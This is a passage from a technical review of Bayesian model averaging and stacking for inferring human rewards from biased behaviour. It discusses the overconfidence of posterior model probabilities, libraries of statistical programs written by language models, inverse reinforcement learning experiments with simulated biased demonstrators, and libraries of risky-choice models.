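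The single fit produces a sample of parameter settings $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^S$ from the model's posterior. Some of these settings are in the sample partly because they explain action $a_i$ well. Without $a_i$ they would be less plausible, so the correction gives each setting a weight of $v_i^s = 1/p(a_i \mid \theta^s)$. The left-out prediction is then

$$p(a_i \mid D_{-i}) \approx \frac{\sum_s v_i^s\, p(a_i \mid \theta^s)}{\sum_s v_i^s}$$

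Suppose four settings assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the action. The plain average is 0.575. The corrected weights are 1.1, 1.25, 2 and 10, which give a left-out prediction of 0.28. The fourth setting has 70% of the weight, so the prediction depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include it.

Even with thousands of settings, a few extreme weights can dominate. *Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* reduces this problem by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for long tails, to the largest weights (the top 20% in Yao and colleagues' preprint) and replacing them with the values expected under the curve. The curve's estimated shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is. If $\hat k$ is above 0.7 for some action, the approximation is unreliable, and the researcher should refit the model without that action.

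In the simulations, the approximation was poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, and stacking was unstable in the smallest samples. By this rule of thumb, a model of human behaviour with five free parameters needs at least 25 observed choices. Yao and colleagues leave the small-sample problem to future research. In a comparison with three predictors and at most 50 observations, they found that stacking and a related method predicted better than a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the parameters together. The mixture model also took about 30 times as long to run.

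### Two theories of voting

One of Yao and colleagues' real datasets comes closer to reward inference, because the quantity of interest is a parameter that describes what people want. The data are 94 observations of voting for the US Senate between 1988 and 1992. According to the proximity theory, voters prefer the candidate whose position is nearest their own. According to the directional theory, they prefer a candidate on their own side of the neutral point, especially one who takes a strong position. The measures of a candidate's advantage under the two theories are highly correlated. The library contains 48 regressions, none of which includes both measures.

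| Estimate (standard error) | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity, first way of placing candidates | −0.22 (0.95) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Proximity, second way | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Directional, first way | 3.58 (2.02) | 2.56 (2.32) |
| Directional, second way | 2.36 (0.84) | 1.93 (1.16) |

Stacking produces more uncertainty than BMA about the directional effect but none about the proximity effect, because it gives almost no weight to any regression that includes proximity, and a regression that omits a variable treats its effect as exactly zero. Stacking also returns a single best set of weights with no measure of their uncertainty, although 94 observations can hardly determine 48 weights precisely.

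Yao and colleagues consider the stacking estimates more reliable because of their other results, but those results are about prediction. When two measures are highly correlated, a regression that includes the wrong one can still predict well. Since nobody knows how much proximity matters to these voters, the example cannot show which estimates are better. It does show that replacing BMA with stacking can make a parameter estimate look more certain.

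### Confident weights that change with the sample

Oelrich and colleagues looked for overconfidence in two published analyses. In the first, Smets and Wouters (2007) compared a base model of the economy with eight variants, each of which fixes part of the model at a particular value. The base model covers seven macroeconomic series and is a common starting point for models used in economic policy. One variant received a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base model received 0.01.

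Oelrich and colleagues then made 1,000 artificial records by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive observations from the real one. This method, a *block bootstrap*, approximates how the results would vary across other samples of the same kind. In 35% of the artificial records, some model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level in one record or another. Smets and Wouters seem to have given the figure of 0.99 little importance, since they kept using the base model.

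The second analysis concerns brain scans of people listening to speech. The original researchers wanted to know in which of three brain regions the sound signal enters the network, and one region had a posterior probability of 1.00 to two decimals. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects 10,000 times. Most resamples strongly favoured the same region, a noticeable share strongly favoured another, and few were inconclusive. A researcher with a different group of 25 people could easily have chosen another region with equal confidence.

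Both reanalyses show that a probability of 0.99 or more was a poor guide to the result in a second sample. They can't show which model is closest to the truth, or whether any of them is close. Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner (2023), in *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison*, make the general point that posterior model probabilities measure uncertainty but are uncertain themselves. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (2019) proposes one correction, which is to average the posterior over bootstrap resamples of the data.

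### Why the odds vary so much

The variance formula that Oelrich and colleagues derived for pairs of linear regressions helps to explain these results. The true noise has variance $\sigma_*^2$, and both models assume that it is $\sigma^2$. Over repeated datasets, the variance of the log odds is

$$\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \|H_1 - H_2\|_F^2$$

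Here $\hat\mu_k$ is model $k$'s best approximation to the true averages, and $H_k$ is the matrix that turns the data into the model's fitted values. The formula contains three causes of overconfidence:

- The models' best approximations differ. This is the term that the discounting example used.
- The models are flexible in different ways. $\|H_1 - H_2\|_F^2$ measures the flexibility that they do not share. It is about 10 for two regressions with five unrelated predictors each, and about 1 if one regression has the same five predictors as the other plus one more.
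- The models understate the noise. The ratio $\sigma_*^2/\sigma^2$ multiplies the left-hand term, and its square multiplies the right-hand one.

Suppose two equally wrong regressions have five unrelated predictors each and $\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2/\sigma^2$ is 20. If the assumed noise variance is correct, the log odds have a standard deviation of 5, and the odds exceed 99 to 1 for one model or the other in roughly 36% of datasets. If the true noise variance is four times the assumed value, the standard deviation is 12.6 and the odds exceed 99 to 1 in roughly 72% of datasets. In both cases, the data favour neither model on average.

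A model of human behaviour can understate noise if, for example, the observer fixes the rationality coefficient too high or counts one weekly decision as seven nightly ones, as in the earlier chore example. Oelrich and colleagues prove their formula only for regressions with normally distributed noise, so it would not give exact figures for models of choice. However, the earlier coin and discounting examples follow the same pattern.

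#### A small library of very different human models

These results count against building a library from a few very different models. An observer who doesn't know how a person makes decisions might do this to cover the range of possibilities, including one model of a perfectly patient person, one of a very impatient person and one of a person who acts only from habit. Oelrich and colleagues discuss similar advice from the statistician David Draper, who recommended comparing widely different models that "stake out the corners in the model space". They agree if the researcher can also fill the space between the corners with many models, but warn that with only a few models, the posterior probabilities are very likely to be overconfident.

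The risk is greater when all the models are badly wrong, because they can then err in opposite directions, whereas models close to the truth must also be close to each other. Models of human behaviour may well all be badly wrong, at least for complicated decisions.

Adding intermediate models makes the odds between neighbouring models less erratic, but it doesn't remove bias from their reward estimates. Including only similar models is no safer, because their estimates are likely to share the same error and their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A diverse library reduces this problem, but its weights may depend on luck.

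It can also be hard to see how different two models are. The variants of the Smets–Wouters model look very similar because each changes only one feature of the base model. Oelrich and colleagues extend their formula to several outcomes at once and find that the odds vary most when the models disagree about a combination of outcomes whose variability they also understate. In an earlier study of a related economic model, errors in forecasting employment almost entirely determined a joint forecasting score, although employment was among the variables that mattered least to a central bank. The weights on human models could similarly depend on a detail of behaviour, such as the time of day a person pays her bills, that has little to do with what she wants.

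In a 2024 comment on the paper by Oelrich and colleagues, Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, said that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than BMA for a discrete set of models, while ordinary Bayesian inference usually works well for continuous parameters. No theory yet covers both cases, and Gelman finds the difference puzzling because one can always embed discrete models in a continuous family or divide a continuous family into discrete models.

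### Libraries written by a language model

A researcher with little time usually compares only a few models, but a language model can write hundreds. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) describes a problem in ordinary English, asks a language model to write many statistical programs for it, fits every program that runs and averages the results by BMA. Each program's prior probability is the probability that the language model writes it. Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not have seen them in training.

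| Problem | Data | Programs that ran | Where the weight went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 22 days | 960 | Mostly one program |
| Is a coin biased? | 20 tosses | 848 to 989, depending on the description | Many programs |
| A candidate's popularity | Polls by three pollsters over a year | 568 | One program |
| Gold content along a rod | 30 tests | 192 | Three programs |
| Gold content along a rod | 150 tests | 71 | One program |

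The rain problem shows how quickly BMA can concentrate its weight on one program. It rained on 8 of the 22 days, which suggests a 36% chance of rain the next day. But the weather stayed the same from one day to the next in 14 of 21 cases, and it had rained on the last three days, which suggests 67%. Averaging all the programs equally gives 57%. BMA gives 79%, because one program that allows for patterns over several days dominates the average. That program may be good, but 22 days is very little evidence for relying on it almost alone.

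Domke compares BMA with the equal average in each problem, which checks whether the weights help. He judges BMA clearly better for the rod with 150 tests, but sees no obvious benefit for the polls or for a problem about temperatures in different cities. These judgements are mostly from graphs of single datasets, but they do show that collapse need not be harmful, since a language model writes many bad programs that an average should give little weight.

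Another weakness of the weights is that they depend on how a model is written. The exact marginal likelihood of a program can't usually be computed, so Domke's method uses a lower bound. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, shows that this bound can differ between two programs for the same model. In a textbook analysis of eight schools, one program draws each school's effect directly from a distribution with an unknown spread, while the other draws a standardised effect and multiplies it by the spread. The two programs describe the same model and should receive the same weight. With a simple version of the bound, one gets 6.1 times the weight of the other. With Domke's procedure, the ratio is up to 1.9 for eight schools and up to 8.9 for a simulated problem with 64 groups.

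Always writing programs in the same style would not solve this, because the better-scoring version differs from problem to problem. Xu also collected 360 programs from six language models and found that each was fairly consistent, with some never writing the first version and others always writing it. The choice of language model can therefore change the weight of a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to the data. A ratio between 1.9 and 8.9 is 0.6 to 2.2 nats, which is too little to explain a weight of 0.998 but enough to reverse the order of two hypotheses when the evidence is close, which is when an average would otherwise reflect real doubt.

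#### Stacking the programs instead

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026), Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, replaced BMA with a form of stacking. They tested it by predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 candidate programs. The researchers discarded the programs that failed to run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and tested the averages on 10 others.

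| Task | Largest BMA weight | Stacking weights | Test score, BMA | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put nearly all its weight on one program after only 20 observations. Stacking used two or three programs, but its weights were still concentrated. They were equivalent to 1.6 to 1.9 equally weighted programs by the measure Bhide and colleagues use, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

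Stacking and BMA did not always give the most weight to the same programs. In the hurricane task, none of the three programs selected by stacking was the one with the highest BMA weight. This is odd, because the stacking objective penalises moving away from the BMA weights. The strength of that penalty was tuned on validation data, and it must have been very weak in this task.

Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking spreads the weight without making predictions worse. The test scores, which are log probabilities, are nearly equal, but they are weak evidence because ten counties are too few to detect a modest difference. Both methods also predict floods and wildfires so badly that their similar scores there matter little. For losses measured in millions of dollars, a forecast that spread its probability evenly between zero and a trillion dollars would score about −138 on ten counties,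 which is better than either method scored for either hazard.

Stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program, but the flood score stayed the same to three decimal places. The simplest explanation is that the two programs make almost the same predictions for the test counties. In that case, dividing the weight between them adds very little uncertainty to the predicted losses, even though the weights look more cautious. Bhide and colleagues removed programs with identical code, but programs with different code can still describe nearly the same model.

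Their method also relies on a lower bound for each left-out prediction, so it may share some of the dependence on wording that Xu found. Ordinary stacking avoids this because it does not estimate the marginal likelihood.

Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the stacking weights recover the true uncertainty, and that the result depends on the quality and diversity of the programs. To test whether the weights recover it, a researcher would need to simulate tasks with a known answer and check how often the mixture's intervals contain that answer.

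## Reward-inference experiments with biased demonstrators

A researcher who simulates a person can choose the person's true reward and then check whether a learner recovers it. This is much harder with real people. *Human irrationality* points out that a researcher who asks people what they value must assume something about how their biases affect their answers, and may never find out if the assumption is wrong. Most of the following experiments therefore use simulated demonstrators with known biases. Two also include real people, who pursued goals the researchers set.

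Most of the experiments compare single human models rather than averaging over a library of them. They are still relevant to averaging because they show how wrong the reward inferred from a misspecified model can be, and whether a model that is only roughly right is worth adding to a library.

### Nine days to finish a paper

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans computed what two learners would infer about a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. On each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. Finishing brings her a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay, and she can't get the reward after the deadline. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

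Both learners know how much utility Alice loses by working and try to infer $R$. One uses only an "Optimal" model, in which Alice plans perfectly but chooses with an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The other uses a "Possibly Discounting" model, effectively a library of two, in which Alice is either the same noisy planner or a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown discount rate.

A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward smaller. The Optimal learner therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice does not care. After six days, it is very confident that $R$ is below 1, meaning that the task isn't worth doing. When she finishes on the last day, this learner can explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of $R$ is back to roughly the prior mean. The learner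 with two models never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Steinhardt and Evans do not set a true value of $R$, so the computation shows that the learners disagree but doesn't measure either learner's error. However, Alice's work on the last day suggests that $R$ is above 1. If so, a helper who relied on the Optimal learner on day six would have been confidently wrong.

The library does well because it includes hyperbolic discounting, the bias the example is meant to illustrate. The result is weak evidence of how well it would handle people who delay for reasons outside the library. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimates how long the work takes, but a learner that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic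 discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing.

Steinhardt and Evans give other examples of this kind. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes he knew it was closed may infer that he wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner may infer that she likes resetting them. Adding more models of discounting to the library would not correct either inference.

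### A goal that takes a hundred days

Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys the task has the reward completely wrong but still predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but small errors in its other assumptions might bring its accuracy below 99%.

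BMA and stacking use log probabilities, which penalise the enjoyment model's wrong prediction on the last day more heavily than a count of correct predictions does. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. Its total loss over the 100 days is 5.6 nats, of which 4.6 come from the last day. A model with the right goal that gives the same probability to each action she takes does better only if that probability is at least 94.6%. If the probability is 93%, perhaps because the model predicts more days off than she takes, the odds favour the enjoyment model by about 5 to 1. After ten such projects, they favour it by about 16 million to 1.

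An obvious objection is that the details of her behaviour would reveal her purpose. People study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure, for example, so the right model should predict these details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they answer it with an example from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated them as plain sequences of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. This analogy does not show how often a wrong model of a person predicts behaviour better than the right one.

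New situations offer better evidence. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the enjoyment model predicts that she will ignore it. Suppose the probability that she takes the shortcut is 1% under that model and 93% under the model with the right goal. Seeing her take it once then adds 4.5 nats in favour of the right goal, which outweighs the contrary evidence from two of the hundred-day projects. Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest identifying and concentrating on the predictions that depend most closely on the reward.

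### Learning the bias from behaviour

An observer who cannot list every possible bias might try to learn how a person plans from data. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on twelve simulated demonstrators. Six always took an action that seemed best to them: an optimal planner, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise added.

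The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. For each demonstrator, the learner was given 8,000 demonstrations and modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network. One method received the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, trained the network on these, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another method received no rewards, so it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the demonstrations.

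For comparison, Shah and colleagues used the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and kept that assumption for every demonstrator. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, with some known rewards | Learned, starting from an optimal planner |
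|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Optimal planner with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Overconfident planner with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

Each fixed assumption was correct for only one of the twelve demonstrators. The learned planners had no list to choose from and could at best approximate the right bias. They did better than the fixed assumptions on average, but not for every demonstrator.

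A learner can score highly on this measure without modelling the person accurately, because it mostly needs to find the most valuable square. An exact version of the optimal planner, without a neural network, earned 96.1% for the Naive discounter despite assuming the wrong bias. When noise was added to the same discounter, the planner earned only 47.7%.

The neural network also introduced errors. For optimal demonstrators, the exact planner earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But the two appear about equal in their averages, since learning with known rewards gained about 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann noise and the network lost about 11.

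#### Better predictions from a worthless reward

The most relevant result for model averaging comes from another version of the method, which trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch instead of starting from an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues tested how well each version predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids, with the rewards unchanged but the walls moved. For the Naive discounter, the version trained from scratch predicted 71.1% of actions correctly, compared with 61.8% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 87.5% for the other version.

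The learner that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing useful about the reward. Testing on new grids with different wall positions did not reveal this. If these two learners were the members of a library, and log probabilities ranked them in the same order as accuracy, both BMA and stacking would favour the one with the nearly useless reward estimate.

Shah and colleagues had expected problems if the learner did not start from an optimal planner, because a planner that maximises a reward behaves identically to one that minimises its negative. Starting there makes the learner more likely to find the sensible combination of planner and reward, but this preference comes from the researchers, not the data.

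The version trained from scratch earned the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that its inferred reward hardly depended on the behaviour it observed.

### Known biases and wrongly assumed ones

Shah and colleagues' results combine errors in the human model with errors from the neural network. The simulations in *Human irrationality* separate the two by using problems small enough for the learner to calculate the posterior exactly. Each of the 20 random environments has 10 states and 2 actions. The reward depends on three numbers with four possible values each, so there are 64 possible rewards.

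The simulated people's biases include myopia, hyperbolic discounting, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control over random events. The score is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour and kept a uniform prior would score $\log 64$, or 4.16 nats.

With the correct human model, the posterior's average log loss cannot be higher than the prior's. When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 10$, inference was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. In those cases, the learner became more certain while moving probability away from the true reward. A well-calibrated posterior can't do this on average, so the result is evidence of overconfidence even though the paper reports no intervals.

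A small grid shows how the error arises. A person who plans only a few steps ahead can see a nearby reward at the bottom of the grid but not a larger one at the top, so she goes to the bottom. A Boltzmann planner would probably do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann planning therefore overestimates how much she values the bottom reward relative to the top one.

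A learner with a roughly correct model of the person's bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true in many cases where the learner knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength. It was also true when the learner confused two kinds of myopia, one in which a person discounts future rewards steeply and another in which they count rewards fully up to some number of steps and ignore any after that.

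This is the best argument in these experiments for a varied library, because it suggests that the library may not need the exact human model if it contains a closely related one. But each part of the reward could take only four values, so a learner with a moderately wrong model could still pick the right value. In the earlier discounting example, where the reward could take any value, the hyperbolic model fitted the choices almost perfectly and still underestimated the reward by about a quarter. The simulations also never used the data to choose between the Boltzmann model and the related one, as averaging over a library would.

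### Making a wrong model gradually better

Alongside the theorems described earlier, Hong and colleagues ran experiments on how the error in the inferred reward changes as the model of the human approaches the truth. They estimated the reward by maximum likelihood, which produces no posterior, so the experiments cannot measure coverage.

In the simplest experiments, a simulated person crosses an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3. Lava squares end the journey with no reward, and a safer waypoint ends it with a reward of 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner is given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates on a scale from 1 to 4.

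The learner assumed a noisily optimal planner with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98. Hong and colleagues gave each demonstrator one of two biases and gradually increased its strength. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they headed for the goal despite the danger. Others discounted the future too steeply and preferred the nearby waypoint. The true human model was therefore outside the learner's set except when the bias was zero.

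Hong and colleagues calculated how often each demonstrator would visit each square instead of drawing a sample, so their estimates are what unlimited data would give, which makes them pseudo-true rewards in the sense used here. In all three grid layouts, a small KL divergence went with a small reward error. Hong and colleagues emphasise that the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, but such a curve is steepest near zero, so the first small departures from the model add the most error per nat.

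#### Landing a spacecraft

The other experiments use *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown "reward" is the pad's horizontal position. Simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. As in the grid experiments, the reward error increased with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game. They trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. A learner that assumed they were playing near-optimally would misjudge where they were trying to land.

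The learner's human model was a mixture of the network trained on people, with probability $\alpha$, and a near-optimal player, with probability $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell, with no sudden large errors.

One of the two models mixed in this experiment was the true human model. The experiment shows that giving more weight to the true model improves the reward estimate, but not that mixing only wrong models does so, as averaging methods such as stacking would when none of their models is true. In a separate test, the learner kept the near-optimal model while the demonstrator moved gradually from near-optimal to human play. The true model was then outside the learner's set, and the reward error again grew with the divergence.

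Both tests depend on the imitation network being a good stand-in for people. It combines ten players into one, so it may describe none of them accurately. The position of a landing pad is also a single number, which leaves much less room for confusion than a person's preferences about work, health and money. The experiments support the claim that small modelling errors often do little harm in simple tasks with one unknown, as one would expect from Hong and colleagues' theorem about curvature.

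### Adjusting the rationality coefficient

Much of the earlier work fixed the rationality coefficient $\beta$ in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether adjusting $\beta$ can make up for a bias the Boltzmann model leaves out.

The simulated people move through grids of coloured squares, and the reward depends on the colours. They choose actions by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, but they calculate the values of those actions in a biased way. Some are myopic, some are optimistic or pessimistic about chance events, and some have an *extremal* bias, which means they care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience.

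Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners. The default learner assumed an unbiased Boltzmann planner with $\beta = 1$. The fitted learner also assumed an unbiased Boltzmann planner, but first estimated $\beta$ from 20 demonstrations for which the reward was known. The "oracle" learner used the true model of the bias. Each learner was then given five demonstrations with an unknown reward, calculated an exact posterior over 1,000 possible rewards, and planned with the posterior mean. The score was the true reward lost by following this plan.

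Fitting $\beta$ reduced the loss for myopia and the extremal bias, but not for optimism. Even where it helped, the fitted learner often did much worse than the oracle. A library of Boltzmann models with many values of $\beta$ would presumably have the same limitation, because it could find a better noise level for a myopic person but not represent the direction in which myopia biases her choices.

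#### Good fit and poor fit can both mislead

To understand the failures, Ghosal and colleagues calculated how closely Boltzmann models with different rewards could match the biased behaviour. For extreme optimism or pessimism, no reward gave a good match. An observer could in principle notice the poor match and distrust the result.

Extreme myopia was more troublesome. When the person's discount factor was 0.1, the Boltzmann model matched her behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted $\beta$ was nearly the same whatever her true reward was. The fitted learner still did worse than the oracle because every sampled reward explained her behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one from the data, and this problem was not detectable from the quality of the fit.

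If nearly every reward fits equally well, an exact posterior should stay wide at first. The experiments with five demonstrations do not show how quickly more data would narrow it around a wrong reward.

#### Too much trust in the demonstrator

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake that lowers her reward by 1 unit, a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ gives that choice a probability of at most 0.37 under her true reward. With $\beta = 10$, the limit is 0.000045, so one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward.

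They also state a more general proposition, that the learner becomes more confident as the assumed $\beta$ increases. Their proof compares only $\beta = 0$ with the limit as $\beta$ grows, and the claim can fail in between. Suppose two rewards are equally likely beforehand, and the option the person chose is better than the alternative by 0.1 under one reward and by 10 under the other. At $\beta = 1$ the posterior probabilities are 0.34 and 0.66. At $\beta = 100$ they are almost equal again, because both rewards now predict the choice with near certainty. The warning about overestimating $\beta$ is still sound for people who make mistakes.

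Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who knew which reward they were meant to pursue. For each of five rewards, every participant gave five demonstrations and answered five questions about which of two paths was better. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. To infer each reward, the learner used a $\beta$ estimated from the data for the other four rewards. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered nearly optimally.

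No learner in this study had the true human model, since nobody knows it for real people. But the sample is very small. Part of the error also came from an awkward interface, which caused random slips that a lower $\beta$ describes well.

### Measuring coverage

These experiments date from 2017 to 2022, but their assumptions remain common. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still use Boltzmann rationality as the standard human model in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They introduce QVIRL, a faster way to approximate the reward posterior, and unlike the earlier studies, they measure coverage.

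They generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and drew a reward for each square from a normal distribution. A simulated demonstrator with $\beta = 2$ then gave five demonstrations of five steps on each grid. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the posterior, and AVRIL, an older fast approximation:

| Method | 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 90% intervals that contain the true action probability |
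|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

The demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule that the learners assumed, so the true human model was in their set. ValueWalk and QVIRL behave as Bayesian theory predicts in this case. AVRIL is overconfident because its computation ties the rewards to a single estimate of the action values, which leaves out much of the uncertainty. Poor coverage in an experiment therefore does not show that the human model is wrong unless the researcher has also checked the computation.

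A researcher could test averaging over wrong models on the same grids. For example, they could simulate a hyperbolic discounter, leave hyperbolic discounting out of the library, and count how often the averaged intervals contain the true reward. None of the experiments described here did this. Steinhardt and Evans averaged over two human models, but for a single imagined record with no stated reward. Bajgar and colleagues measured coverage using only the correct human model.

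Such a test should report coverage separately for visited and unvisited squares. Five demonstrations of five steps reach at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the intervals for the rest depend largely on the prior. If the demonstrator visited 25 squares and the intervals contained the truth for only 50% of those but 90% of the others, overall coverage would still be 74%.

The earlier discounting example, in which both models in the library are wrong, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. If we drew many records of 100 choices from the person in that example and applied BMA to each, only about one in eight of the 90% intervals would contain the true reward. With 1,000 choices, almost none would. Adding the true discount function to the library would raise the share at 1,000 choices to about 90%.

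## Human choice data and the search for a true model

BMA's guarantees apply to real people only if they match a model in the library. Researchers have compared hundreds of models of human choice, mostly in experiments where people choose between gambles or divide money. These data can show that the named theories are incomplete and that some other model predicts better. Choices alone give much less support to the further claim that the better model reveals what people value.

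### Averaging 549 models of risky choice

Balcombe and Fraser (2015), in *Parametric preference functionals under risk in the gain domain*, applied BMA to a library of models of human behaviour. They used data that Stott had collected earlier from 90 people choosing between pairs of gambles. Each gamble had two possible payoffs, and nobody could lose money.

Nearly all the models combine the same kinds of parts:

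- a value function, which says how much each sum of money is worth to the person (six versions)
- a weighting function, which says how much each probability counts (seven versions, one of which takes probabilities at face value)
- a choice rule, which turns the difference between two gambles into a probability of choosing one (five curves, and three ways of measuring the difference)

One of the five curves, the logit, is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Another assumes the person picks the better gamble with a fixed probability, however much better it is. The library also includes three versions of the "priority heuristic", in which people compare payoffs and probabilities one at a time without trading them off.

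Balcombe and Fraser calculated the marginal likelihoods under three assumptions about how people differ. The best value function was always a simple power of the payoff, but the other parts changed:

| Assumption | Best weighting function | Best choice curve | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same model and parameter values | Prelec | Logit | −4,199.75 |
| Everyone has the same model but their own parameter values | Goldstein–Einhorn | Two-parameter beta | −3,524.85 |
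| Everyone may have their own model | Either of these | Two beta curves or a fixed error rate | −3,518.49 |

Both analyses strongly favour particular models, but which ones depends on whether people can have different parameter values. In the pooled analysis, which assumes everyone is identical, the odds are about 78,000 to 1 in favour of the Prelec function over the Goldstein–Einhorn function. When people have their own parameter values, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 in favour of Goldstein–Einhorn. Similarly, the logit curve has about 99% of the weight in the pooled analysis but loses to the two-parameter beta curve by 76 nats when parameter values vary between people.

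Treating everyone as identical is clearly wrong, since dropping that assumption improves the best score by 675 nats. Whether people need different models is less clear. Letting each person use any of the 549 models lowers the score for the whole library by 103 nats, because it spreads each person's prior probability over many poor candidates. Balcombe and Fraser then searched for a smaller set and found six models that together beat the best single model by about 6 nats. They chose the six using the same data, so this small advantage is weak evidence that people need different models.

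Results vary widely between individuals. Taking probabilities at face value is part of the best model for 20 people, but it is the worst weighting function for 68. The priority heuristic fits very poorly when applied to everyone, yet one version of it is the best model for five people. The logit curve is best for only two people, compared with 21 for the probit, which has almost the same shape. The average gap between those two curves is about half a nat per person, which may come more from the priors than from how people choose.

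These differences affect the inferred reward because the chosen weighting function partly determines how much a person seems to value money. Suppose she is indifferent between \$30 for certain and an even chance of \$100 or nothing. If she gives the even chance a weight of 0.5, \$30 is worth half as much to her as \$100, but if she gives it a weight of only 0.4, \$30 is worth 40% as much.

Balcombe and Fraser conclude that no single model predicts everybody adequately, and that even the whole set does not account for every individual. But marginal likelihoods only compare the models in the set with one another, so researchers need a predictor from outside the set to find out how far the whole set falls short.

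### Learning a model from ten thousand problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built such a predictor in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks that kept the structure of a classical theory but learned its functions from the data. In expected utility theory, for example, a gamble's value is the sum of the utilities of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The network kept this formula but could learn any smooth utility function.

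They tested each model on about 1,000 problems that it had not seen. One of their measures is how often the model and the majority of participants favour the same gamble:

| Model | What it can learn | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | One utility function and one weighting function | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each, combined according to the pair of gambles | 84.15% |
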